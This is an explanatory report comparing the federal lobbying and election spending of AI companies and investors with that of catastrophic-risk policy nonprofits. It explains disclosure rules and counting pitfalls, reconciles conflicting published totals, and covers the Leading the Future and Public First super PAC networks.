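# AI industry lobbying and the capacity of catastrophic-risk policy advocates

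## The two sides being compared and the rules that count their spending

Technology companies, their suppliers and their investors lobby the US government over AI safety, trying to shape the laws that will govern their products. A much smaller set of nonprofits lobbies for catastrophic-risk measures, which are laws, rules or export controls meant to reduce the chance of advanced AI causing mass harm, for example by requiring safety tests, incident reports or outside audits. Estimates of how unequal the two groups are, and of how far that inequality determines what governments do, depend a good deal on what one counts.

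A company's total lobbying spending does not show how much it spent on AI safety policy. Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, more than any other large technology firm, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. That figure covers all of Meta's business in Washington, most of which may have nothing to do with AI safety. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported $2.11 million for the same quarter, according to the news site Infobae. Its total covers both ordinary commercial requests and topics on which the company has at times wanted the same rules as the nonprofits.

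Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in remarks carried by Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability. He may well be right about the general direction, but "all" is harder to defend, since Anthropic was one of the three companies whose record spending the article described.

### Who stands on each side

Large technology companies such as Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Apple are the oldest part of the industry side and lobbied heavily on privacy, tax and competition before AI became a separate lobbying issue. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models, overlap with this group. Google and Meta belong to both, while OpenAI and Anthropic are newer arrivals. Chip makers have a separate interest because export controls limit where companies like Nvidia can sell their processors.

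The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz registered to lobby for the first time in 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), which described its co-founder Marc Andreessen as a vocal opponent of AI regulation. Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman later pledged money to Leading the Future, a political network that aimed to raise $100 million, according to Texas Public Radio's *Big tech's big spending in politics* (2025).

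Trade groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce lobby for many companies at once, but a joint industry body need not lobby. In the summer of 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to engage with governments on AI policy, and Axios reported at the time that the forum did not plan to lobby.

The other side consists of catastrophic-risk policy organisations, nonprofits whose main policy aim is to reduce such risks through research, lobbying or public campaigning. Two of the better known are the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. This group excludes other critics of the AI industry, such as the watchdogs Public Citizen, Issue One and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which produce many of the lobbying counts in circulation. These three often want tighter rules for AI companies, but they mostly work on consumer protection, corruption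 and the influence of money.

Much AI lobbying belongs to neither side. More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, overwhelmingly for corporate interests, according to a Public Citizen report described in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). These lobbyists were not all defending AI developers, because many companies with an interest in AI are the developers' customers or opponents. Axios found that in 2023 the organisations listing AI in their filings included Coca-Cola, Nike and the major sports leagues, and that AARP, which represents older Americans, lobbied on age discrimination by hiring software. Music companies and songwriters want protection from AI firms that use their work, and Bloomberg Government reported that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid more to registered lobbyists in 2025 than Anthropic did.

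### Why Anthropic fits neither side

Anthropic sells frontier models, competes with OpenAI and Google, and wants government contracts. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company disclosed lobbying on Defense Department procurement, AI in health care, and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme. Any large supplier might lobby on similar issues. But Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 safety and transparency law for frontier developers, and has long argued for export controls on advanced chips.

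The company can lobby in both directions even on a single topic. Infobae found that Anthropic's filing for the third quarter of 2026 listed the export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on sales of AI chips abroad. In June, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic itself. Axios reported that the company's models went offline and it rushed to negotiate. Some of Anthropic's 2026 lobbying on "export controls" may therefore have aimed to restrict other companies' chips, and some to get its own models back on sale, but the public record does not separate the two.

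An interest in safety policy also does not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. OpenAI's lobbying topics for the same quarter included cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and frameworks for safety oversight. A company can lobby on a safety rule to get it passed, weakened or blocked.

The side on which Anthropic is counted can noticeably change a comparison. In *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*, Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies, including Anthropic, in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. To estimate how many people lobbied against catastrophic-risk measures, a researcher would have to exclude at least some of Anthropic's lobbyists and then find out what the other five companies' lobbyists were working on. The safest treatment is to list Anthropic's spending separately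 and check whether a conclusion still holds when that spending is moved from one side to the other.

### Who has to register as a lobbyist

Most figures for federal lobbying come from reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), which Congress passed in 1995 to replace a 1946 law (Congressional Research Service, *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*). The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who receive the reports, explain the rules in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). The guidance does not have the force of law, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the Act.

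Everything starts from the definition of a lobbyist. A person is a lobbyist for a client if:

- the client employs or retains that person for pay;
- the person makes more than one lobbying contact for the client; and
- lobbying activities take up at least 20 percent of the time the person works for that client over any three-month period.

A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a covered official, made on the client's behalf, about a subject listed in the Act. These subjects are chiefly legislation, federal rules and programmes, and nominations. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the top five levels of executive appointees, generals and admirals, and some lower-ranking political appointees. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a company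 engineer who talks to career scientists at an agency is usually not making a lobbying contact.

Asking for a meeting or the status of a bill does not count as a contact if the caller does not try to influence the official. Answering a subpoena does not count either.

The 20 percent test applies to a wider category, lobbying activities, which includes research, planning and other background work intended for use in contacts. A policy analyst who spends weeks on a memo for a senator's office is engaged in lobbying activities even if a colleague delivers the memo.

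Registration also depends on spending. A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter. An organisation with in-house lobbyists need not register if its total lobbying expenses are $16,000 or less in a quarter. These thresholds date from January 2025, and the officers adjust them for inflation every four years. A firm or organisation above its threshold must register within 45 days after a qualifying lobbyist makes a second contact or after it hires someone to do so, whichever comes first.

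A person must meet all the conditions to count as a lobbyist under the Act. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and speaks to officials, while the other spends 25 percent and speaks to none. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much the client pays.

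Registered organisations and firms report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. They list the general issue areas, the specific issues and bill numbers, the chambers and agencies they contacted, the names of active lobbyists, and a single estimate of lobbying money, to the nearest $10,000. They do not have to divide that money by issue or say whether they want a bill to pass.

This is a serious limit for anyone studying AI policy. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter of 2026 on lobbying about intellectual property, tariffs, children's online safety and chip manufacturing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. No filing shows what share of that spending concerned AI. Specialised AI companies have mixed agendas too. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies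 lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for the industry, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

### Adding up the reports without counting money twice

An organisation with its own lobbyists must report all of its lobbying expenses, including salaries, overheads, travel and every payment to an outside lobbying firm. The cost of sending a chief executive to lobby counts even if the executive falls far short of the 20 percent test. The outside firm files its own report for the same client and enters the same payment as income.

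In one of the official examples, a trade association spends $10,000 on its own lobbying staff and pays $7,000 to an outside firm, so its lobbying cost is $17,000. Adding the association's expenses to the firm's income from it gives $24,000, because the $7,000 is counted twice. Rounding raises the apparent total in the published figures to $30,000, since the association would report $20,000 and the firm $10,000.

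The right procedure is to use the client's own total if it files one and ignore the firms' income from that client. An organisation that has no lobbyist on staff and works only through outside firms files no expense report, so the firms' income is the only record of its spending. Some small nonprofits may therefore appear in the data only as a firm's client.

Unlike spending totals, a full count of the lobbyists working for a company has to combine the company's own reports with those of the outside firms it hires, because each names only its own lobbyists.

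Trade association dues create a second overlap. A registered company must include the part of its dues that pays for lobbying in its own total, and the association reports that spending too. Adding the Chamber of Commerce's total to its members' totals therefore counts some of the money twice, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

### The LDA method and the tax-code method

Organisations can also choose between different definitions of lobbying when they calculate their expenses. The reporting form has a box for each.

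| Box on the form | Who may use it | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, the LDA definition | Any organisation with in-house lobbyists | Federal lobbying and the work behind it, without state or grassroots lobbying |
| Method B, tax code section 6033(b)(8) | Charities | Federal, state and grassroots lobbying, with fewer executive branch officials covered |
| Method C, tax code section 162(e) | Companies and trade associations | The same broader range of activities, again with fewer executive branch officials covered |

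*Nondeductible Lobbying and Political Expenses under the Internal Revenue Code* (2008) defines grassroots lobbying as trying to influence the public on elections, legislation or referendums. If a company buys advertisements urging residents of a state to contact their representatives about a bill, Method A leaves the cost of the advertising space out of the company's total. Under the tax-code definition, the company must include that cost, and the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House forbid it to subtract state or grassroots spending afterwards. An organisation that chooses a tax-code method must use it for the whole calendar year.

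A tax-code total can be higher than an LDA total for the same work because it includes more kinds of activity, or lower because it covers fewer officials. Nvidia reports under the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the LDA definition, according to Infobae. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million and Anthropic reported $2.11 million, but because they used different definitions, the $40,000 difference doesn't show that Nvidia spent more on lobbying.

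One total reported for the same quarter also appears to involve double counting. Infobae gave a combined figure of about $7.5 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, which it took from POGO, the publisher of *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributed the gap to the different accounting methods, but these cannot explain it because their effects are already included in the amounts the companies reported. Adding the outside firms' income a second time would create such a gap.

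That is an inference, though Nvidia's running total gives it some support. Infobae reported that Nvidia spent $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026, and that its third-quarter spending was its highest ever, up 53.5 percent from the second quarter. The second quarter would then be about $1.4 million and the first about $2.5 million, which is more than the supposed record. The nine-month total probably includes something that the quarterly figures do not.

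### Election money, nonprofit forms and other terms

Lobbying reports cover attempts to influence officials, while election money goes through separate bodies under separate rules. A corporate PAC (political action committee) collects limited donations from a company's employees and gives limited sums to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Registered lobbyists and their employers also file twice-yearly reports of their federal campaign contributions of $200 or more, separate from the quarterly lobbying totals.

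Nonprofits come mainly in two legal forms, named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it must keep its lobbying within a limit and stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and need not publish its donors, which makes it a common channel for dark money, political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. The IRS's *Proxy Tax* describes reporting and notice requirements for 501(c)(4) groups and business leagues that spend money on lobbying. Many advocates run one organisation of each kind, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund, so a count that covers only the charity can miss most of the lobbying.

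Preemption happens when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters here because several states have moved faster than Congress to regulate AI, and a company that wins preemption can remove many state rules at once.

A like-for-like ratio compares the same kind of spending on both sides, such as each side's reported lobbying spending. Comparing a company's lobbying total with a nonprofit's entire budget is not like for like, because the budget may also pay for research, events and rent.

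In philanthropy, neglectedness means how few resources already go to a problem. Donors use it as a clue to how much an extra dollar or worker would achieve, reasoning that the first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities. It is only a clue because a cause can have little money either because donors have overlooked it or because money does little to help.

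## What technology companies report spending on lobbying

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta reported spending $5.9 million on federal lobbying, Apple $3.1 million, Nvidia $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These were quarterly records for every company except Meta. The annual totals below are in millions of dollars and cover everything a company lobbied on, from taxes to children's safety. A dash marks a missing total.

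| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 19.0 (nine months) |
| Amazon | over 10 | – | 17.9 | 8.8 (six months) |
| Alphabet (Google) | over 10 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 (six months) |
| Microsoft | over 10 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.6 (six months) |
| Apple | – | – | 2.5 (third quarter only) | 3.1 (third quarter only) |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.64 | 4.95 | 4.69 (nine months) |
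| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.8 | 2.99 | 3.75 (nine months) |
| Anthropic | – | – | 3.1 | 5.64 (nine months) |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | – | 1.3 (third quarter only) | – |

Most figures in the 2025 column come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, which also gives each company's percentage change from 2024. The 2024 totals for Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI are approximations calculated from those percentages. Nvidia's 2023 figure is its total since December 2022 minus its 2024 and 2025 spending. Amazon's 2025 total is a Bloomberg figure cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

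OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles lobbying filings, lists Meta's total spending for 2023, and *AI Lobby Expands* (2024) gives OpenAI's for the same year. Henshall (2024) wrote in TIME that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft had each spent more than $10 million on lobbying, and that nobody knew how much of it concerned AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives single-quarter figures for Apple and Andreessen Horowitz in 2025.

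The 2026 column adds up quarterly figures. The first-quarter figures come mainly from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Munis' *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026). The second-quarter figures come mainly from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

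### Where the growth is

Meta spends the most by a wide margin, but its spending has stopped growing. It reported $19.0 million for the first nine months of 2026, compared with about $19.8 million for the same period in 2025. The 2025 figure is Meta's annual total minus the $6.5 million it reported for the fourth quarter, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Microsoft's annual total has barely changed since 2024.

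The newer companies account for most of the recent increase. Anthropic spent about $2.3 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025 and $5.64 million in the same months of 2026. OpenAI spent more in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Issue One noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists in mid-2022.

Together the three reported spending $14.1 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, still less than Meta alone. Anthropic accounted for 40 percent of the three companies' total, and its share is the fastest-growing of the large ones. Because Anthropic is also the company that most often asks for safety rules, its share complicates the use of AI companies' lobbying growth as evidence of rising opposition to such rules.

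The Next Web reported that seven of the largest US technology companies, including Tesla, spent $21.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. The eight largest defence contractors spent $19.68 million. The technology companies' spending is therefore high but not unprecedented in Washington, at about the level of an industry that depends on government contracts.

### Why two counts of the same company differ

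Alphabet's 2025 lobbying total is $16.62 million in Issue One's analysis and $13.10 million in the Bloomberg count. Microsoft's is $10.1 million in Issue One's analysis and $9.36 million in Bloomberg's. The gap for Alphabet was proportionally larger in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.3 million against $3.57 million.

The figures probably differ because some counts leave out subsidiaries. Alphabet files through companies such as Google and YouTube, as Munis explains, so a count of only Google's main filing misses the rest. Legis1, a service that compiles lobbying records, warns that publishers consolidate subsidiaries differently and that filers amend their reports later. The table uses the higher Issue One figures for both companies because they are closer to what each corporate group spent as a whole.

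Totals for "Big Tech" differ even more because each publisher chooses which companies to count. For 2025, Issue One reported $71 million for eight companies, Moore reported more than $105 million for eleven, and the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gave $109 million for the sector. Issue One's list includes ByteDance, Snap and X but omits Apple, Anthropic and Amazon, the second-largest spender in the table. That list suits an organisation that campaigns about social media, but its total is a poor measure of the AI industry's lobbying spending.

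Daily averages of lobbying spending are a poor guide to trends because they don't all count the same days. Minkin (2025), in *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms*, reported nearly $400,000 for every day Congress was in session during the first nine months of 2025. Issue One's figure for that full year was nearly $330,000 per session day. Its figure for the first half of 2026 was a little over $230,000, but that is an average over calendar days. The entities that Issue One tracked in 2026 spent 10 percent more in that half than they had in the first half of 2025.

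### The $7.5 million that should be $5.79 million

POGO estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, which is $1.7 million more than the total in the companies' own filings. The Verge also added up the filings and got $5.8 million, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

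Nvidia's numbers allow a fairly good test of whether the difference comes from counting outside firms' fees twice.

Nvidia reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), $1.25 million in the second and $2.15 million in the third, for a total of $4.69 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which drew on POGO's analysis, gave $6.04 million for the same period, which is $1.35 million more, or $450,000 a quarter.

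The growth rates give a second estimate of the extra amount. Nvidia's own figures rose 72 percent between the second and third quarters, but Infobae reported a rise of 53.5 percent. Adding about $430,000 to Nvidia's figure for each quarter would lower the growth rate from 72 to 53.5 percent. Together, the two estimates suggest an extra $430,000 to $450,000 a quarter.

Infobae and Issue One both report that Nvidia spent $640,000 on lobbying in 2024, but their figures for 2025 differ by about $1 million. Fees to outside firms could explain the difference. BGR Government Affairs and The Vogel Group both file reports as lobbying firms with Nvidia as their client, and a gap that appears only in 2025 would be consistent with Nvidia having begun paying outside firms substantial sums that year.

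Anthropic and OpenAI can account for much of the remaining gap. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid them $330,000 for AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia's $450,000 brings the total to $1.27 million. Anthropic had hired three new firms since the start of the year, so its outside fees may well have been higher by the third quarter.

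Confirmation would still have to come from POGO or a complete set of the firms' reports, but $5.79 million is the figure to use.

The error also led POGO to understate growth over the second quarter, which it reported as 23 percent, while the companies' own filings show 31 percent. Its estimate of about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, is presumably too high for the same reason. The three companies' own reports for 2026 total $14.1 million.

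### How many lobbyists the companies have

Six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Thirty of them worked at outside firms that represented two or more of the six. The total rose to 324 in the second quarter.

Alphabet accounts for the whole increase, having gone from 88 lobbyists to 111, while Meta stayed at 86 and the other four companies lost six in total. Headcounts can change for many reasons. For example, a company might hire one large outside firm that registers a dozen people who each do a little work.

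Nvidia's first-quarter report, an example of the entries behind these counts, names five in-house lobbyists, four of whom list earlier jobs in Congress or the executive branch. All five appear under each of the report's five headings: trade, energy, labour and competition, the computer industry, and defence. Under trade, the report lists three bills on chip exports and remote access to chips. Under the other four headings, it lists broad subjects and notes that they involved no specific legislation. It gives a single spending total of $1.29 million for all five headings.

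### Counting everyone who mentions AI

Another approach is to search all federal lobbying filings for mentions of AI, whoever the client is. According to Henshall, the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. *AI Lobby Expands* reported that OpenSecrets, which searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", counted 460 in 2023 and more than 550 in the first half of 2024. Late or amended filings could explain the small difference for 2023.

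Public Citizen counted 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, which was 26 percent of all registered federal lobbyists and 168 percent more than in 2022. According to Moore's account of the analysis, only federal budget, tax and health care issues drew more lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and the tax-software company Intuit with 51. Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were corporations or corporate trade groups.

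The same article also gives a larger number, 6,110 lobbyists in 2025, up from 1,672 at the end of 2022. The 3,570 and 6,110 figures cannot both be counts of individual people. If 3,570 is 26 percent of registered lobbyists, there were about 13,700, and 6,110 would be 44 percent of them. The larger figures may include a lobbyist once for each AI client, though this is a guess. The 3,570 figure is the one that matches the claim of one in four.

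Issue One counted 89 Meta lobbyists in 2025, and Public Citizen found 55 who worked on AI. If both used the same filings in the same way, about three-fifths of Meta's lobbyists worked on AI at some point that year. The share of all Meta lobbyists' time spent on AI was surely smaller, and the share spent on catastrophic risk smaller still.

Searches like these overstate growth in one respect, because filers choose their own words and many have had reason to describe old work as AI work since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Public Citizen also included filings that mentioned autonomous systems or data centres but not AI. The number of lobbyists who named data centres rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025, and much of their work presumably concerned electricity and planning permission. However, Moore notes that many organisations probably disclosed AI-related work under phrases such as "energy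 infrastructure", which the search would miss.

### How Bloomberg Government reached $130 million

The most-quoted estimate of AI lobbying spending comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. It found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. The total since the start of 2023 was nearly $300 million.

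The analysts searched lobbying firms' reports for a list of keywords. When a report contained one, they counted all of the firm's income from that client for the quarter. They then added up the income. The total excludes the reports that companies and trade groups file for themselves.

The keyword list is broad. Besides "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", it contains "self-driving", "robotics", "internet of things", "big data", "GPU" and "smart glasses". The total therefore includes carmakers that lobby on rules for autonomous vehicles.

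Counting all the income from each contract that mentions AI makes the figure even larger. If a hospital chain pays a firm $100,000 in a quarter to lobby on drug prices, Medicare payments and one AI bill, all $100,000 goes into the total, as Bloomberg Government acknowledges in its notes on the method. This also exaggerates the trend, because the entire contract enters the count when a client adds a line about AI, even if nothing else changes. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "every client has AI embedded now."

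Leaving out the companies' own reports, by contrast, greatly understates their spending. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid outside firms $772,000 for AI-related lobbying and spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying overall, according to Oprysko's figures. Anthropic's $490,000 in such payments was 31 percent of its total for that quarter, and OpenAI's $330,000 was 32 percent. The method therefore captures about a third of what each company reported. Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in all of 2025, less than it reported for the third quarter alone.

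The money also comes from clients with opposed interests. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbying firms more than $1 million in 2025, mainly to protect copyright against AI companies. The second-largest client in early 2026 was Coretsu, a start-up that sells AI tools to the government. It paid five firms $610,000 in one quarter, more than Anthropic did. More than 100 organisations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in that quarter. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy told Oprysko that much of the work involves companies "trying to understand what's coming."

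So the $130 million measures how much business AI brings to Washington's lobbying firms. It is too broad to be an estimate of the AI industry's spending, and it leaves out most of what the largest AI companies spend. Adding it to the companies' own totals would count some payments twice.

A later Bloomberg Government figure is not comparable with its earlier series. Oprysko reported that firms earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year before. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, yet the earlier article reported $37.2 million, in the last quarter of 2025, as a record. Bloomberg Government must have changed its keywords, coverage or counting method between the two articles, so an unknown part of the apparent growth of more than 40 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 comes from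 that change.

### Trade groups and smaller AI companies

The US Chamber of Commerce reported spending $71.2 million on federal lobbying in 2025, the most of any organisation, according to Legis1. The eight technology companies in Issue One's analysis together spent almost exactly the same amount. The Chamber lobbies for businesses of every kind, and an unknown share of its spending went to AI.

Groups that work mainly for technology companies spend far less under their own names. In the second quarter of 2026, TechNet reported $440,000 and NetChoice $60,000. The Data Center Coalition reported $420,000 for the first quarter, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios. Issue One's total of $41.8 million for the first half of 2026 includes TechNet and NetChoice, so it probably counts some membership dues twice. The overlap can't be large, because the two groups together spend only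 $500,000 a quarter.

Smaller AI companies also spend substantial sums on lobbying. Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, reported $1.2 million, and Shield AI, which makes autonomous military aircraft, reported $1.4 million, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Shield AI's filings refer to policy on autonomy technology and unmanned systems. Both figures count as AI industry lobbying, but it is much less clear whether they count as opposition to catastrophic-risk measures, since a defence company can spend that much on winning contracts.

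### Lobbying outside Washington

Many of the AI safety bills that companies have fought over were state bills, but most of the totals above exclude state lobbying. Munis reported that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on frontier developers' liability after a disaster. Their federal figures exclude anything they spent on state lobbying there. Nvidia's tax-code total, by contrast, should include any state lobbying it did.

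California and New York each run their own lobbying disclosure systems. Meta spent about $1.04 million on lobbying in California in the first nine months of 2025, roughly a twentieth of its federal spending in the same period. However, $1 million may buy more attention in a state capital than in Washington, because a state legislature is much smaller than the federal government.

Companies declare their yearly spending on lobbying European Union institutions in a separate record, the EU transparency register, which reports it in bands. These figures therefore cannot simply be added to the quarterly dollar amounts companies report in the United States.

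## Election spending by AI industry groups and by groups that want stricter rules

Companies and investors also spend money on elections, where the gap between the two sides is much smaller than in lobbying. Each side has one large network of super PACs. Leading the Future, which AI investors and executives fund, wants light regulation, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stricter rules.

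The table shows how much each network had spent for and against candidates, in millions of dollars, by 26 October 2026, eight days before the midterm elections for Congress. The figures come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which analysed campaign finance records from the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | 27.4 | 23.3 |
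| General elections | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Total | 34.8 | 24.4 |
| Part of the total spent on Alex Bores | 8.2 (against him) | 13.2 (for him) |

Leading the Future outspent Public First by 1.4 to one overall. More than half of Public First's money went to a single Democratic primary in New York. Excluding that race, Leading the Future spent $26.6 million and Public First spent $11.3 million, a ratio of 2.4 to one.

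### Leading the Future and its affiliates

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants federal law to preempt state AI laws. Its main super PAC collects donations and passes much of the money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Adding up the receipts of all three would therefore count some money twice. A fourth body, Build American AI, is a dark-money nonprofit that runs issue campaigns, some through paid influencers.

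A few people supplied most of the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler put Andreessen and Horowitz's total political giving for the cycle at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, mostly to Republicans. It is unclear how much of their other giving was related to AI policy.

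The network promised more than $100 million at its launch but had raised just over $50 million by the end of 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In April 2026 it claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later gave a figure of $125 million.

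Both figures look too high to count only money in the super PACs. The network had spent $23.5 million by late June, according to an OpenSecrets tally reported by WYSU (2026), and its main super PAC had $31 million left in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Unless the affiliates were holding tens of millions more, the larger totals probably include pledges or gifts to the nonprofit. At least one pledge fell through when Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which put the network's final spending at $54 million or more.

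Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to Sledge, Fairshake built a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the rules the industry wanted, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's chief spokesman. A fund like this may also influence politicians it never advertises against, because they can see what happened to its targets.

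Apart from its campaign against Bores, Leading the Future spent $19.2 million in the primaries on 14 Democrats and 21 Republicans, an average of about $550,000 each. It spent similar amounts on each party's candidates. The advertisements often left AI out. One of the first supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned only investment in American technology (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, CNN). Gober's victory is therefore weak evidence that voters in his district wanted lighter AI rules.

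### Meta's super PAC and the corporate PACs

Meta launched its own bipartisan super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to Gold. Groups report spending on state candidates in state disclosure systems, so the federal totals in the table understate the industry's total election spending.

The companies' corporate PACs are a much smaller source of election money. Federal law lets such a PAC give a candidate up to $5,000 for a primary and another $5,000 for a general election. Leading the Future spent an average of about 55 times that $10,000 total on each candidate it supported in the primaries. A corporate PAC's contributions can earn some goodwill in many congressional offices, but they will rarely change a race.

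### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Public First has a similar structure. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, campaigns on policy and passes money to the super PACs.

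Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit Public First Action in February 2026. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against AI regulation, WYSU reported. Scripps News later reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, so the company presumably gave about $20 million more after February. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

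Anthropic made its gifts on the condition that the money not go to elections. A Public First spokesman said the February gift was restricted to educating the public about AI policy, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted. But a restricted gift can still help a group's election work by freeing other donors' money for it. Public First Action had transferred nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC by July, according to Axios. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X also gave, but the nonprofit does not publish its donors, so outsiders cannot check whose money it transferred.

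The reported totals are also hard to reconcile. If Anthropic's half of the $80 million could not be spent on elections, about $40 million remained for them. But according to NDTV Profit, Public First told reporters it had put more than $63 million into the midterms.

The network may have raised another $20 million or more from other donors, or the $63 million may include advertisements that praise a politician's record without asking for votes, which a nonprofit may treat as public education. The second explanation fits the FEC records better. In July, Public First Action announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The network's super PACs spent only about $7.4 million for and against Republicans in all the primaries, and $1.1 million on general elections of any kind. Anthropic's money may therefore have paid for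 advertising about politicians in an election year without breaking the condition. This remains a guess until Public First publishes an account of where the $63 million went.

### Which groups are about catastrophic risk

Of the groups that spend on elections, Public First comes closest to being a catastrophic-risk group. It wants more transparency from frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes preemption of state AI laws. Two of the candidates it helped, Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, wrote safety laws for frontier developers. A third, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

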